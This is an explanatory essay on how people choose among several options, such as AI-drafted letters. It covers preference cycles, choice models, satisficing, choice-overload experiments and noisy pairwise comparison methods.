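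Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, a single score per answer can match a group's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. With three answers, about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. If at least three people rank the answers at random, the chance of a cycle approaches 100 percent as the number of answers grows. This holds even when some answers are moderately more popular than others. Cycles should be rarer when people largely agree about quality, as they might about whether a letter gets the dates right.

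One person can produce the same pattern by choosing whichever option wins on most criteria. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on AI judges, describes a judge that compares answers on rigor, vividness and richness and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. The tenant could do this with legal strength, tone and brevity. If the letters rank A, B, C on legal strength, B, C, A on tone and C, A, B on brevity, the tenant will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, without any noise or change of mind. The tenant can avoid this cycle by scoring each letter on all three criteria and adding up the scores, because totals always form a ranking.

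### When a third option changes the choice between two others

A ranking also implies that adding a third letter does not change which of the first two the tenant prefers. In 1982 the consumer researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported an exception, now known as the decoy effect. An option that is clearly worse than one of the others, but not clearly worse than the rest, can draw people toward the option that beats it. If the tenant is undecided between a friendly and a stern letter, adding a clumsier version of the friendly letter might make the original look better. In models such as Thurstone's, a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones, so these models cannot produce the decoy effect.

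Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appeared mainly when a few numbers described each option, and usually disappeared when people saw or experienced the options more directly. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and have no strong prior preference. A tenant reading whole letters may not notice that one is worse unless it is nearly identical to another and has an obvious flaw.

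Near-copies can also have the opposite effect by splitting the choices. Suppose the tenant is equally likely to send the friendly or the legal letter, and the assistant adds a near-copy of the friendly one. The extended Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on the other options, so it gives each letter a one-in-three chance. More plausibly, the two friendly letters would split the original's 50 percent, and the legal letter would stay at 50 percent.

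Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this with four AI judges that chose among two or three answers to each of 200 requests. In sets of three, replacing an unrelated third answer with one from a close relative of answer A's model raised the odds of choosing answer B over A by about 10 percent. When they compared choices within each request, the average effect was much smaller and no longer statistically clear. When people rated several answers on one screen, the ratings shifted clearly for only one pair of related models. The evidence that near-copies of AI outputs mostly take choices from each other is therefore still weak, especially when people choose.

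### Preferences over AI outputs without a single score

Most direct measurements of cycles in AI evaluation are of AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested how three older models compared long answers to the same question. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7 percent of testable triples, Llama 4 in 12.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3 percent. By the noise formula, a person with a test-retest agreement of 80 percent would produce cycles in about 5 percent of triples, and a person with 68 percent agreement, the rate in the memory study, would do so in about 12 percent. These rates therefore need not mean that the judges have cyclic preferences.

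*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests another explanation: pooling choices from several consistent rankings makes a model look incoherent. This applies Regenwetter and colleagues' argument to language models.

A single score per model does not fully explain people's votes on chatbots, but the votes show little sign of cycles. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million votes and found that those between two versions of one model were more lopsided than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with log-odds 1.37 times as large. Between two sizes of the same model, the log-odds were 1.26 times as large as predicted. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7 percent of their direct contests, excluding ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. One possible reason is that people misjudge near-copies in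 mostly the same ways, and these shared errors cancel in a comparison.

Statistical models that can represent cycles predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores. This result is about the average strength of AI models across many requests, so cycles could still exist among particular answers. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection from an earlier set of votes, even though the full set of results did not form a ranking.

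The best-known way to represent cycles is the general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. It gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, answer i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and its advantage over answer j in log-odds is

$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

If b is 1 for every answer, the advantage of answer i over answer j becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Each answer's two numbers can also be drawn as an arrow from the center of a circle. If three arrows of length 1 are equally spaced around the circle, each answer has an advantage of 0.87 over the next and beats it 70 percent of the time, and the last beats the first equally often.

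Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four datasets in which they had built cycles from existing ratings, for example by treating honesty as better than truthfulness, truthfulness as better than helpfulness, and helpfulness as better than honesty. The model predicted every comparison correctly. A Bradley-Terry model scored 50 to 63 percent, close to the most it could, because a single score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them. On a standard test of reward models, it beat the Bradley-Terry model by 7.4 percentage points with a small base model and 1.3 with a larger one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes separating preferences into a part that forms a ranking and a part that forms cycles.

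### Choosing when there is no ranking

The tenant can still rule out dominated letters, which are worse than another letter in some respect that matters and better in none. If the tenant wants a letter that is legally strong, friendly and short, they have no reason to send one that is weaker, less friendly and longer than another. They can rule it out without deciding how much each attribute matters.

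The tenant can then look for a letter that beats each of the others. Such a letter can exist even if the rest form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle, while a fourth beats each of them by majorities of 51 to 53 percent. If no letter beats all the others, the tenant can pick the one that beats the most others.

When the top three letters form a cycle, the tenant should repeat the three comparisons on another day. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons are independent, the chance that noise produces the same cycle again is at most one in eight. If the tenant's ranking can change between comparisons, the chance is at most about 30 percent. A cycle that returns several times is more likely to be real, and the tenant can ask which attribute decided each comparison. If the tenant ignored small legal differences in two comparisons and their sum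 decided the third, the tenant has to decide how much friendliness to give up for legal strength. Otherwise, the tenant can send any of the three, since each beats one of the others and loses to one.

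## Finding out how many of the shown options a person evaluates

Ranking sixteen letters requires reading all of them, and people often read only some. The options a person seriously evaluates are their consideration set. Suppose the assistant drafts twenty letters and lists them in random order, and the tenant reads only the first five. With the usual 10 points of noise, the tenant gains 8.2 points, the same as from a list of five. Reading all twenty with the same care would gain 13.2 points. So k in the gain formula is the number of letters the tenant evaluates, and using the length of the list instead overstates the gain.

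### When another option is worth reading

People seriously consider only a few options when buying ordinary products, too. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) compiled averages from market research on goods such as beer, shampoo and cars. Depending on the product, buyers seriously considered about 2 to 8 brands, in categories that offered 6 to 47.

Hauser and Wernerfelt explain this as a balance of costs and benefits. In their model, a buyer adds another brand only if this raises the expected value of the best brand in the set by more than the cost of considering it. When all brands are equally good on average and their values vary independently along a normal curve, the condition is

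$$\sigma \times [m(k+1) - m(k)] > c$$

where k is the number of brands already in the set, σ is the spread in value and c is the cost of considering one more. Their σ describes how much a brand's value changes from one occasion to the next. The tenant sends one letter and judges it with noise, so σ becomes s_q × ρ, or 7.1 points.

The second letter the tenant reads then adds 4.0 points to the expected gain, the third adds 2.0, the fourth 1.3, the fifth 0.9 and the eighth 0.5. If the tenant would give up one point of quality to avoid reading a letter, they should read four. If they would give up only half a point, they should read eight. They should read fewer letters when their judgment is noisier, because each letter adds less. With 20 points of noise, a tenant who would give up one point to avoid reading a letter should stop at three.

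An option that is worse on average can still be worth including in the set if its value varies a lot. Hauser and Wernerfelt's example is retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin, which a buyer might keep for the few dinners it suits. Likewise, a letter with an unusual opening may be worth reading because it could be the best.

The model fits data on how many brands people consider. For example, it predicts that 34 percent of deodorant buyers consider three brands, and the actual share was 32 percent. This fit is weak support for the model because Hauser and Wernerfelt did not measure anyone's costs. They assumed a shape for the distribution of costs across buyers and chose its parameters to match the data. They acknowledge that other models might fit equally well, and they do not assume that buyers perform the calculation.

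### Rules for screening a long list

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described a simpler rule, now called satisficing, in which a person examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Suppose the tenant loses one point for each letter read and sends the first that seems worth at least 70. On average, the tenant reads about four of the sixteen letters and gains 9.1 points, compared with 7.3 for always reading four. This rule does better because the tenant stops early after a good letter and continues after several poor ones. The advantage depends on the threshold, since a tenant who accepts any letter that seems better than average reads about two and gains 5.6 points.

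Satisficing also makes people choose earlier options more often. With the threshold at 70, the tenant sends the first letter on the list 24 percent of the time and the eighth less than 4 percent of the time, even though the order is random and the tenant has no preference for early positions.

Tversky proposed another rule, elimination by aspects, in 1972. A person picks an important attribute, drops every option that falls short on it, and repeats this with other attributes until one option remains. A tenant might first drop all letters that don't cite the law, then all those longer than a page. A letter that fails the first test is dropped, however good it is in other ways. Payne (1982) points out in *Contingent Decision Behavior* that elimination may also leave no second choice. If the tenant finds a mistake in the surviving letter, the rule does not indicate which of the others to send.

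People often combine elimination with careful comparison. In an experiment Payne published in 1976, participants choosing between two options weighed good points against bad ones. When they had more options, they first eliminated some by simpler rules. This held for 17 of 18 participants, but a later study found it in only 14 of 25.

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) used a computer simulation to measure how much such rules reduce the quality of choices. The program chose among two, five or eight options, each with two, five or eight attributes. Full weighing means scoring every option on every attribute, weighting the scores by importance and adding them up. The table gives each rule's gain over random choice as a share of the gain from full weighing with no limit on steps. The ranges cover four kinds of choice problem. The strict limit allowed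 50 mental steps, while full weighing took 160 on average.

| Rule | Gain with no limit | Gain with a strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 100% | 12–28% |
| Satisficing | 3–32% | 4–30% |
| Elimination by aspects | 54–67% | 48–65% |
| Elimination to three or fewer, then full weighing | 66–84% | 27–48% |

Elimination followed by weighing took about two-thirds as many steps as full weighing. Under the strict limit, elimination alone usually did better. Payne and colleagues conclude that, under such a limit, it is better to examine every option briefly than to examine only some of them thoroughly.

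Satisficing did badly partly because the simulated version required an option to pass a cut-off on every attribute, and chose at random if none did. With eight attributes and a cut-off at 30 percent of the scale, only about 6 percent of options pass. A tenant who judges each letter as a whole does not have this problem.

Payne and colleagues also gave people 15 seconds to choose among four gambles, which took them about 50 seconds without a time limit. In the first half of the trials, people achieved 33 percent of the possible gain with the limit and 63 percent without it. In the second half, they achieved 63 percent with the limit and 61 percent without it. With practice, people apparently found shortcuts that lost little of the possible gain, at least for gambles described by a few numbers.

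### What people look at

Eye tracking can show which options a person looks at before choosing. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011), 41 hungry students had three seconds to choose among pictures of 4, 9 or 16 familiar snacks. They had already rated each snack and could eat one of their choices afterwards. Choice efficiency is 0 percent for a snack of average rating and 100 percent for the best in the set.

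| Snacks shown | Snacks looked at | Chance of seeing the best one | Choice efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 68% | 71% |
| 9 | 4.9 | not given here | 58% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 43% | 50% |

Reutskaja and colleagues found that students looked at slightly more snacks when the set was larger, but the share they looked at fell from 83 percent to 35 percent. The figure for nine snacks appears only on a chart. Students were only slightly more likely to look at good snacks than at others, and they did not always choose the best available snack even when they had seen it. They chose the best snack they had seen 83 percent of the time if it was the last new one they looked at, but only 38 percent of the time if they had looked at four others since.

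Students can get better snacks from larger sets even as their efficiency falls, because the best of sixteen is better than the best of four. If the ratings roughly followed a normal curve, the students gained about 0.73 standard deviations from four snacks, 0.86 from nine and 0.88 from sixteen. Going from nine to sixteen added almost nothing, and someone who always picked the best snack would have gained as much from three or four as the students did from sixteen. The ratings had a maximum, so the true increase was probably even smaller.

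In sets of nine, students chose the central snack about 60 percent more often than average, partly because they had to stare at a cross in the center of the screen before each trial. Efficiency was 91 percent when the snacks a student liked best happened to be where that student looked most, and 30 percent when the snacks the student liked least were there.

The students were more likely to stop searching after seeing a snack they liked, but they did not follow a strict satisficing rule. Even a top-rated snack ended the search less than half the time, and the chance of stopping rose gradually as time passed. Letters take over a minute to read and the tenant has no three-second limit, so the number of snacks viewed is weak evidence of how many letters a tenant would read.

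### Order effects in AI lists

There is little direct evidence on how far people read through lists of AI outputs. The closest recent result comes from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), a study of how popularity influences choices. People favored early positions far more than most language models did, including when they judged the items independently. Satisficing and giving up partway could both produce this preference, so it does not show how many items people read.

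Asking an AI system to do the first screening does not remove the problem. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models choosing among 160 candidates concentrated on the early part of the list, and a similar pattern remained when the researchers reversed the numbering. Bito, Ren and He (2025) found in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* that models' recommendations depend heavily on the order of the items they receive. An assistant that sorts the twenty letters may therefore put one near the top partly because it wrote that letter early.

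### The gain after screening

The effective number of options is how many randomly chosen options a person would have to read, with their usual accuracy, to gain as much as they actually do. For a tenant who reads the first five of twenty unordered letters, it is five, though screening can raise it.

Suppose the tenant skims the opening line of all twenty letters, keeps the five most promising and reads those properly. The result depends on how strongly the impression from the opening line (the cue) correlates with true quality. The figures below assume that errors in the cue are unrelated to errors in the later reading.

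| Correlation of cue with quality | Gain (points) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 11.4 | 11 or 12 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 19 |

At five seconds per opening line and 75 seconds per letter, the whole procedure takes about eight minutes, compared with twenty-five for reading everything. Even with a weak cue, one with a correlation of 0.3, the tenant saves seventeen minutes and loses less than two points.

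The tenant cannot choose a good letter that they have already used the cue to rule out. At a correlation of 0.3, the best of the twenty letters misses the final five a little more than half the time. A tenant who read without error would gain 14.9 points by reading those five, compared with 18.7 by reading all twenty.

The tenant could also divide the time equally among all twenty letters. Spending 19 seconds on each takes as long as reading five properly. The tenant's accuracy is 0.71 when reading properly, and skimming all twenty gives a higher gain than reading five if accuracy stays above 0.44.

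Screening goes wrong when the cue is unrelated to quality, because the tenant spends time skimming and still ends up with five random letters. A cue that favors bad letters is worse. Careful reading also corrects less than the table implies if the tenant makes the same error at both stages. For example, a tenant who shortlists letters with legal-sounding headings, and then overrates them again on reading, is unlikely to notice the mistake.

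When the tenant reads from the top, the assistant's ordering acts as the cue. An order that even loosely matches what the tenant wants makes the first five letters better than a random five. If the assistant puts the most agreeable letters first but the tenant needs a firm one, the correlation may be negative.

### Measuring the effective number

The housing charity could find out how many letters its clients read by showing only the opening line of each letter and recording which ones they open and for how long. A 300-word letter that was open for five seconds probably went mostly unread. A long viewing time is weaker evidence that the client read the letter, because they may have been doing something else. The charity should look at individual clients as well as the average. If half of them read one letter and the other half read nine, the average is five, but the average gain is only 5.3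 points, compared with 8.2 if every client read five.

Shuffling the list separately for each client makes it possible to check how many letters clients read without tracking what they view. If everyone read all twenty letters and ignored position, half the choices would fall in the last ten places. If only 15 percent do, and each client either reads everything or never gets past the tenth letter, then about 30 percent of clients read to the end.

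The charity can also show the same client the same letters in a new order. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) used this method on an AI system that selected images. In one version of the test, the system changed its choice when the order changed on 54 percent of 300 prompts. On the prompts where its choice stayed the same, its gain over random selection was about 2.6 times its overall gain. People also change their choices because of selector noise, so the charity would need to repeat some lists in the original order and compare how often the choice changes with and without reordering.

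An adviser could test whether clients find a good letter by writing one that is clearly better than the assistant's and planting it at a random position among nineteen others. Suppose clients choose it 80 percent of the time from a list of four, which they read in full, but only 32 percent of the time from the list of twenty. Dividing 32 by 80 suggests that they read it 40 percent of the time, which corresponds to reading about eight of the twenty letters. This estimate is too low if the planted letter loses to some of the additional competitors, so the planted letter has to be good enough that almost anyone who reads it will choose it.

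## What experiments show when the number of options is varied

A client who reads more letters may not send a better one. Many experiments have varied the number of options, usually to look for choice overload, which is any harm caused by adding options. They measure four outcomes: whether people choose at all, how satisfied they are, how often they find the best option, and how good the chosen option is. Only the last, compared with the quality of a random pick, measures selection gain.

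A longer list can improve one outcome and worsen another. For example, it leads to better letters but also, because of the optimizer's curse, to more disappointment. A long list can also do harm by making people give up, even if it contains excellent letters. Suppose everyone sends a letter when there are four to choose from, and sending nothing is worth 30 points. With the usual noise, tenants who send a letter average 67.3 points when choosing from four and 72.5 when choosing from sixteen, so the longer list is better only if fewer than about 12 percent of tenants give up.

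### The jam study

The best-known experiment, published in 2000 by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, measured whether people choose at all. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams on display, and gave everyone who approached it a coupon for a dollar off. Of the shoppers who stopped at the table, 30 percent bought a jam when 6 were on display, compared with 3 percent when there were 24.

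More shoppers stopped at the larger display, so it may have attracted people who were less interested in buying. In *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) avoid this problem by counting everyone who passed the table. Of these shoppers, 12 percent bought jam when six were displayed and 2 percent when twenty-four were. They also point out that sales should have risen with the larger display. If a shopper is equally likely to want each jam, independently of the others, and six jams persuade 12 percent of shoppers to buy, then twenty-four should persuade about 40 percent. Real tastes overlap, so the expected increase is smaller, but a shopper who can ignore the extra jams has no reason to buy less often.

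Iyengar and Lepper also let people choose a chocolate from either 6 or 30 options. People with 30 options enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated their chosen chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people with 6 options. When offered a box of chocolates or money for taking part, 12 percent of people with 30 options took the chocolates, compared with 48 percent of those with 6.

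Later attempts to repeat these results failed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a version of the jam study, run in an upscale German supermarket with about twice as many participants as the original, that found almost no effect. Attempts with exotic chocolates and with jelly beans also found no overload. The new experiments differed from the originals in country and small details of procedure, but an effect that disappears with such changes is a poor basis for a general rule.

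### What the meta-analyses found

Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. The smaller sets averaged 7 options and the larger ones 34. For each condition, they calculated the difference in outcome between the two set sizes in standard deviations. Positive numbers indicate overload, and negative numbers indicate a benefit from more options. The effect in the jam study was 0.77. The mean across all conditions was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

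The effects varied more than chance would explain. The estimated true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so moderate harm and moderate benefit are both common across settings. People with expertise or clear prior preferences benefited from larger sets. Published articles reported more overload than unpublished work, and later studies reported less than earlier ones. This pattern is common when a surprising first result is easier to publish than the weaker results that follow.

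Most of these experiments measured satisfaction or whether people made a choice, and a few measured how much they consumed. The mean is therefore weak evidence about selection gain, because some people might have chosen much better options from the larger sets without reporting more satisfaction.

The consumer researchers Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected that the mean combines conditions with opposite effects. In an experiment Chernev published in 2003, participants chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The larger set harmed those with no clear ideal in mind (an effect of 0.72) but helped those with one (−0.36), a difference that averaging the two effects would hide. Chernev and colleagues also argued that a mean of zero is consistent with overload occurring under particular conditions.

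In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, Scheibehenne and colleagues (2011) answered that most of the experiments had tested for a general effect of set size. When they excluded the conditions that involved prior preferences, expertise or time pressure, the mean effect rose only to 0.04. Excluding their own studies as well raised it to 0.14, which was still not clearly different from zero. They also noted that participants had no strong prior preferences in 58 of the 63 conditions. A larger set is more useful to people who know what they want, but it does not reliably overload those who don't.

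Both sides accept that circumstances matter, and the dispute is mostly about how often they produce harm. In 2015, Chernev and colleagues published their own meta-analysis, which attributes the variation to four factors:

- how difficult the task is, for example because of a deadline
- how complex the set is, for example because the options are hard to compare
- how uncertain people are about their preferences
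- whether people intend to choose or only to browse

They conclude that overload is a robust effect after accounting for these factors. A tenant who must reply today and can't decide between a friendly letter and a stern one would be at greater risk of overload than one with a free evening and a clear aim.

In *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, Zhang and Xu (2021) try to explain the conflicting results with a single curve. They suppose that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak comes earlier for some people and tasks than for others. Most experiments compare only two set sizes. More options help if both sizes are well below the peak and hurt if both are well above it. Experiments should disagree most when their two sizes lie on either side of a typical peak, because a small shift in the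 peak can then reverse the result.

Zhang and Xu tested this on the data from the 2015 meta-analysis, after excluding studies in which people chose between whole assortments. They sorted the experiments by the average of their two set sizes and measured how widely the effects varied at each average. The effects varied most at averages of 10 to 12 options, and much less at the lowest and highest averages. In their mathematical models, this pattern does not arise if satisfaction only rises or only falls with more options, or if it always peaks at the same number of options.

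This evidence for a peak is indirect, and some of the disagreement near 10 may come from how researchers designed their studies. Chernev's experiments with 4 and 16 chocolates, which average exactly 10, compared groups in which he expected opposite effects. Zhang and Xu report that the pattern held when they left out studies one at a time, but that check could miss the effect of a design shared by several studies. Their method also cannot locate the peak for a particular task, so it does not show that 10 to 12 options is a good number to offer.

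In an online experiment that was later reanalyzed, 611 people chose a chocolate from sets of 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72. Satisfaction was highest with between 24 and 50 options, but standard tests found no significant effect of set size.

Satisfaction questions can fail to measure quality even when they seem to be about it. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), participants considered sets of 4 to 24 mugs and said whether they felt overwhelmed or confused. For satisfaction, they said whether they would have chosen their "first priority" if they were buying a mug. A tenant could sincerely answer yes to the same question about a letter that makes the landlord refuse the repair.

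### Larger experiments on whether people choose

In the largest recent experiment, *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million shoppers on the sites of the Chinese company Alibaba. These shoppers had asked a seller about a product but had not bought it. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, each shopper received a follow-up message listing that product first, then up to three similar ones. Purchases were highest when the message listed two products in total and fell with three or four.

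Up to 64 percent of the fall in sales came from shoppers who did not click on any product. The original product was always at the top, so the others should have been easy to ignore, yet adding them still reduced sales. This is better evidence than the jam study that extra options can discourage people, although the effect may depend on the setting. These shoppers had already hesitated over a purchase and could leave without losing anything, whereas a tenant who has asked an assistant for a letter usually needs one. The experiment also did not measure whether the shoppers who bought something chose well.

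Dean and colleagues argue that the usual test misses many cases of choice overload. Most experiments check whether a larger share of people choose nothing, or keep a default, when options are added. But a larger set is more likely to contain something a person likes, so this share should normally fall. If it falls by less than expected, some people may be overloaded even though more people make a choice.

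Their example has three options and a default of keeping what one has. Each option alone leads 20 percent of people to give up the default, and any two together lead 40 percent to do so. The three options must therefore appeal to different people, so offering all three should lead 60 percent to give up the default. If only 50 percent do, the larger set has led some people to keep the default when they would have chosen an option from a smaller set. The usual test would not detect this overload, because the share of people choosing an option still rises from 40 to 50 percent when the third is added.

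Dean and colleagues asked 1,832 people to choose between a guaranteed $3.50, which was the default, and other amounts of money, each written in words as a sum they had to work out. Each person made ten choices, one with all twelve sums available and the others with only one or two. On average, people kept the $3.50 less often when all twelve sums were available, so a conventional analysis would probably have found no choice overload. But in 15 of the 78 possible small sets, people kept the $3.50 significantly less often than in the full set. Adding more sums to those small sets apparently made people more likely to keep it.

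Researchers who pick out the small sets with the lowest rates after the fact risk a version of the optimizer's curse, because some rates will be low by chance. Dean and colleagues corrected for this and still found overload, even with their most cautious test. With a more sensitive test, they found that people kept the default more often than expected even when they had only two sums to choose from. The finding may not extend far beyond tasks where evaluating each option takes effort. When they applied their tests to another team's experiment with six lotteries, they found no overload, possibly because the default there was obviously worse than the lotteries.

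Even very large experiments can mislead if they report a rate per option. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) covers 3.4 million recommendations. Readers clicked on twice as many articles when they saw ten as when they saw one, so the share of recommended articles they clicked on fell by a factor of five. The paper interprets this drop as a sign that readers may quickly feel overloaded, but readers who want only one article will always click on a smaller share of a longer list, whether or not they feel overloaded.

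### The drone experiment

*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the tenant's task, since people had to pick one of several AI-generated designs. The participants were 156 students at an American university, of whom 29 were drone hobbyists and the rest were taking an engineering course. Each student solved three problems, with 2, 8 and 16 drone designs to choose from. For each problem, they chose once from pictures, once from performance data and once from both.

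Accuracy was highest with performance data alone. According to the main text, 155 participants picked the better of two drones in this condition, which would be 99 percent of 156. But the percentages in the appendix fit a total of 160 responses, which makes the rate 97 percent. The table shows these results and hover times calculated from the appendix. Hover time is how long a drone can hold its position in the air.

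| Designs shown | Chose the optimum | Expected by chance | Average hover time of all designs (seconds) | Average hover time of chosen designs (seconds) | Longest hover time available (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 50% | 320 | 422 | 429 |
| 8 | 48% | 12.5% | 226 | 279 | 309 |
| 16 | 41% | 6% | 151 | 211 | 238 |

The experiment by Xu and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that a large number of options can overwhelm designers and lead to worse choices, because each set size came with a different problem and different drones. The problem with two drones was also unusually easy. The better drone hovered twice as long, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less, so choosing it required no trade-offs, unlike the choices among eight and sixteen drones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to test the number of options. They reversed the order of the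 two larger problems for some students, which made no significant difference.

The "optimum" also depends on how Xu and colleagues combined the measurements. They gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lift in effect received half of the total weight. In the problem with eight drones, 24 percent of responses went to a drone that hovered two seconds longer than the optimum and cost 37 percent less, but lifted only about a quarter as much. That might be a sensible choice for a task that needs little lift. The researchers adopted this scoring method after collecting the data. With their first method, the results for eight drones had looked very different from those for sixteen.

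### Why missing the best option more often does not prove overload

Someone who picks at random finds the best of two options 50 percent of the time and the best of sixteen 6 percent of the time, so accuracy would fall as the list grows even if nobody were overloaded. Relative to chance, the students did better with more drones. With two drones, they found the best one about twice as often as random picking would, and with sixteen, almost seven times as often.

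Dividing accuracy by chance exaggerates success on long lists, however, because the ratio can reach sixteen with sixteen options but only two with two. The correction used in Cohen's kappa, which gives 0 for chance and 1 for perfect accuracy, produces scores of 0.94 with two drones, 0.40 with eight and 0.37 with sixteen. Almost all of the decline came between two and eight drones, which is also where the trade-offs first appeared.

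Even when accuracy is corrected for chance, a near miss still counts as a failure. A tenant who has sixteen letters and always sends one of the best four, each equally often, would find the best letter only 25 percent of the time but gain 12.0 points on average. A tenant who always finds the better of two letters would be right 100 percent of the time but gain only 5.6 points on average.

The opposite problem is also possible. Another tenant might find the best of sixteen letters 25 percent of the time and otherwise pick at random from the other fifteen, gaining only 3.5 points. The two tenants who choose from sixteen letters are equally accurate, but one would do better with a list of two and the other would do much worse. An experiment that reports only how often people found the best option would show the same result for both.

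Accuracy is expected to fall somewhat as the list gets longer, even if a person judges each option just as well. Each added letter is another one the person might mistake for the best. Longer lists also tend to include more strong letters, so the best and second-best are closer in quality. People therefore confuse those two more often but lose less quality when they do.

### Experiments on the quality of the choice

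The drone data allow a rough calculation of selection gain. When students chose from performance data, their drones hovered longer than a random pick by 102 seconds with two options, 53 seconds with eight and 60 seconds with sixteen. These figures are hard to compare because the two drones in the two-option problem differed so much. In standard deviations of the hover times on each list, the gains were 0.94, 0.96 and 1.17. The same calculation for maximum lift gives 0.94, 0.98 and 0.91.

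The selection gain therefore stayed about the same or rose slightly while accuracy fell by more than half. A perfect chooser would have gained much more from the longer lists. For hover time, the students achieved 94 percent of the possible gain with two drones, 64 percent with eight and 69 percent with sixteen. These comparisons all involve different problems, and no single measurement fully measures how good a drone is.

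The way the drones were presented mattered more than their number. When students saw only pictures, they found the optimum 11 percent of the time with two drones and about 1 percent of the time with eight or sixteen, much less often than chance. Compared with a random pick, the drones they chose hovered on average 85 seconds less with two options, 14 seconds more with eight, and 22 seconds less with sixteen. The students strongly preferred symmetrical, conventional-looking designs, and some of the best performers looked odd. If hover time is what matters, this preference is a stable error large enough to make the selection gain negative. Xu and colleagues note that the students may have seen practical problems in the pictures that the simulator did not model, such as difficult maintenance.

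Adding pictures to the data also lowered accuracy, from 97 to 64 percent with two drones and from 41 to 24 percent with sixteen. Some students said they did not trust a strange-looking design to work in real life, regardless of its numbers. This suggests that when an AI assistant offers many proposals, removing a misleading cue may help more than shortening the list.

The earlier experiment with hungry students and snacks better measures how quality changes with set size, because the students had rated every snack beforehand. Their estimated gain rose slightly in larger sets, even though the three-second limit should have made overload more likely.

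Iyengar and Lepper measured a different kind of quality and found, in one study, that students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. The students may have chosen less suitable topics, or chosen equally well but put less effort into writing. If the cause was less effort, a tenant who only has to send a finished letter would not be affected, but one who plans to revise it might be.

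The housing charity could measure selection gain more directly with its own clients. It would ask the assistant for a large pool of letters for each client, then show the client a random selection of either four or sixteen. An adviser who knows the client's aims would score the letters using criteria written down in advance, without knowing which one the client chose. Because both lists come from the same pool, a random pick has the same average value in both groups, so the charity can compare the scores of the chosen letters. With the usual noise, the expected difference is 5.2 points, and about 40 clients per group would be enough to detect it four times out of five. The charity would need more if the adviser's scores are noisy. It should also count the clients who send nothing, since leaving them out would make a discouraging list look better than it is.

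## Planning how many comparisons are needed to find the best option

A tenant who wants the best of sixteen letters can compare them two at a time. If every judgment were correct, fifteen comparisons would be enough, since each one rules out a letter. The tenant could run a knockout, comparing the letters in pairs and then pairing the winners until one is left. Or they could keep the better letter from each comparison and compare it with the next.

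Both methods work badly when judgments are noisy. Suppose the tenant picks the worse letter in 30 percent of comparisons. The best letter must win four matches to win the knockout, which has a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴). Keeping a running favorite finds the best letter only 15 percent of the time, because it may have to win as many as fifteen matches. A random pick would find it 6 percent of the time.

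### When every comparison is equally unreliable

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) introduced the standard model of this problem, in which each comparison independently gives the wrong answer with probability p. The obvious remedy is to repeat each comparison and take the majority answer. If p is 30 percent, the majority of 29 answers is wrong about 1 percent of the time. A knockout tournament with 29 comparisons per match finds the best letter 95 percent of the time, but it takes 435 comparisons.

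Feige and colleagues save comparisons by comparing each pair more times in later rounds, which have fewer matches. In their example, each pair is compared once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third and so on. For sixteen letters that makes 37 comparisons, and the best letter wins 40 percent of the time. The tenant can make failure as rare as they like by multiplying the number of comparisons in every round by the same factor. For a given failure rate, the total number of comparisons then grows only in proportion to the number of letters.

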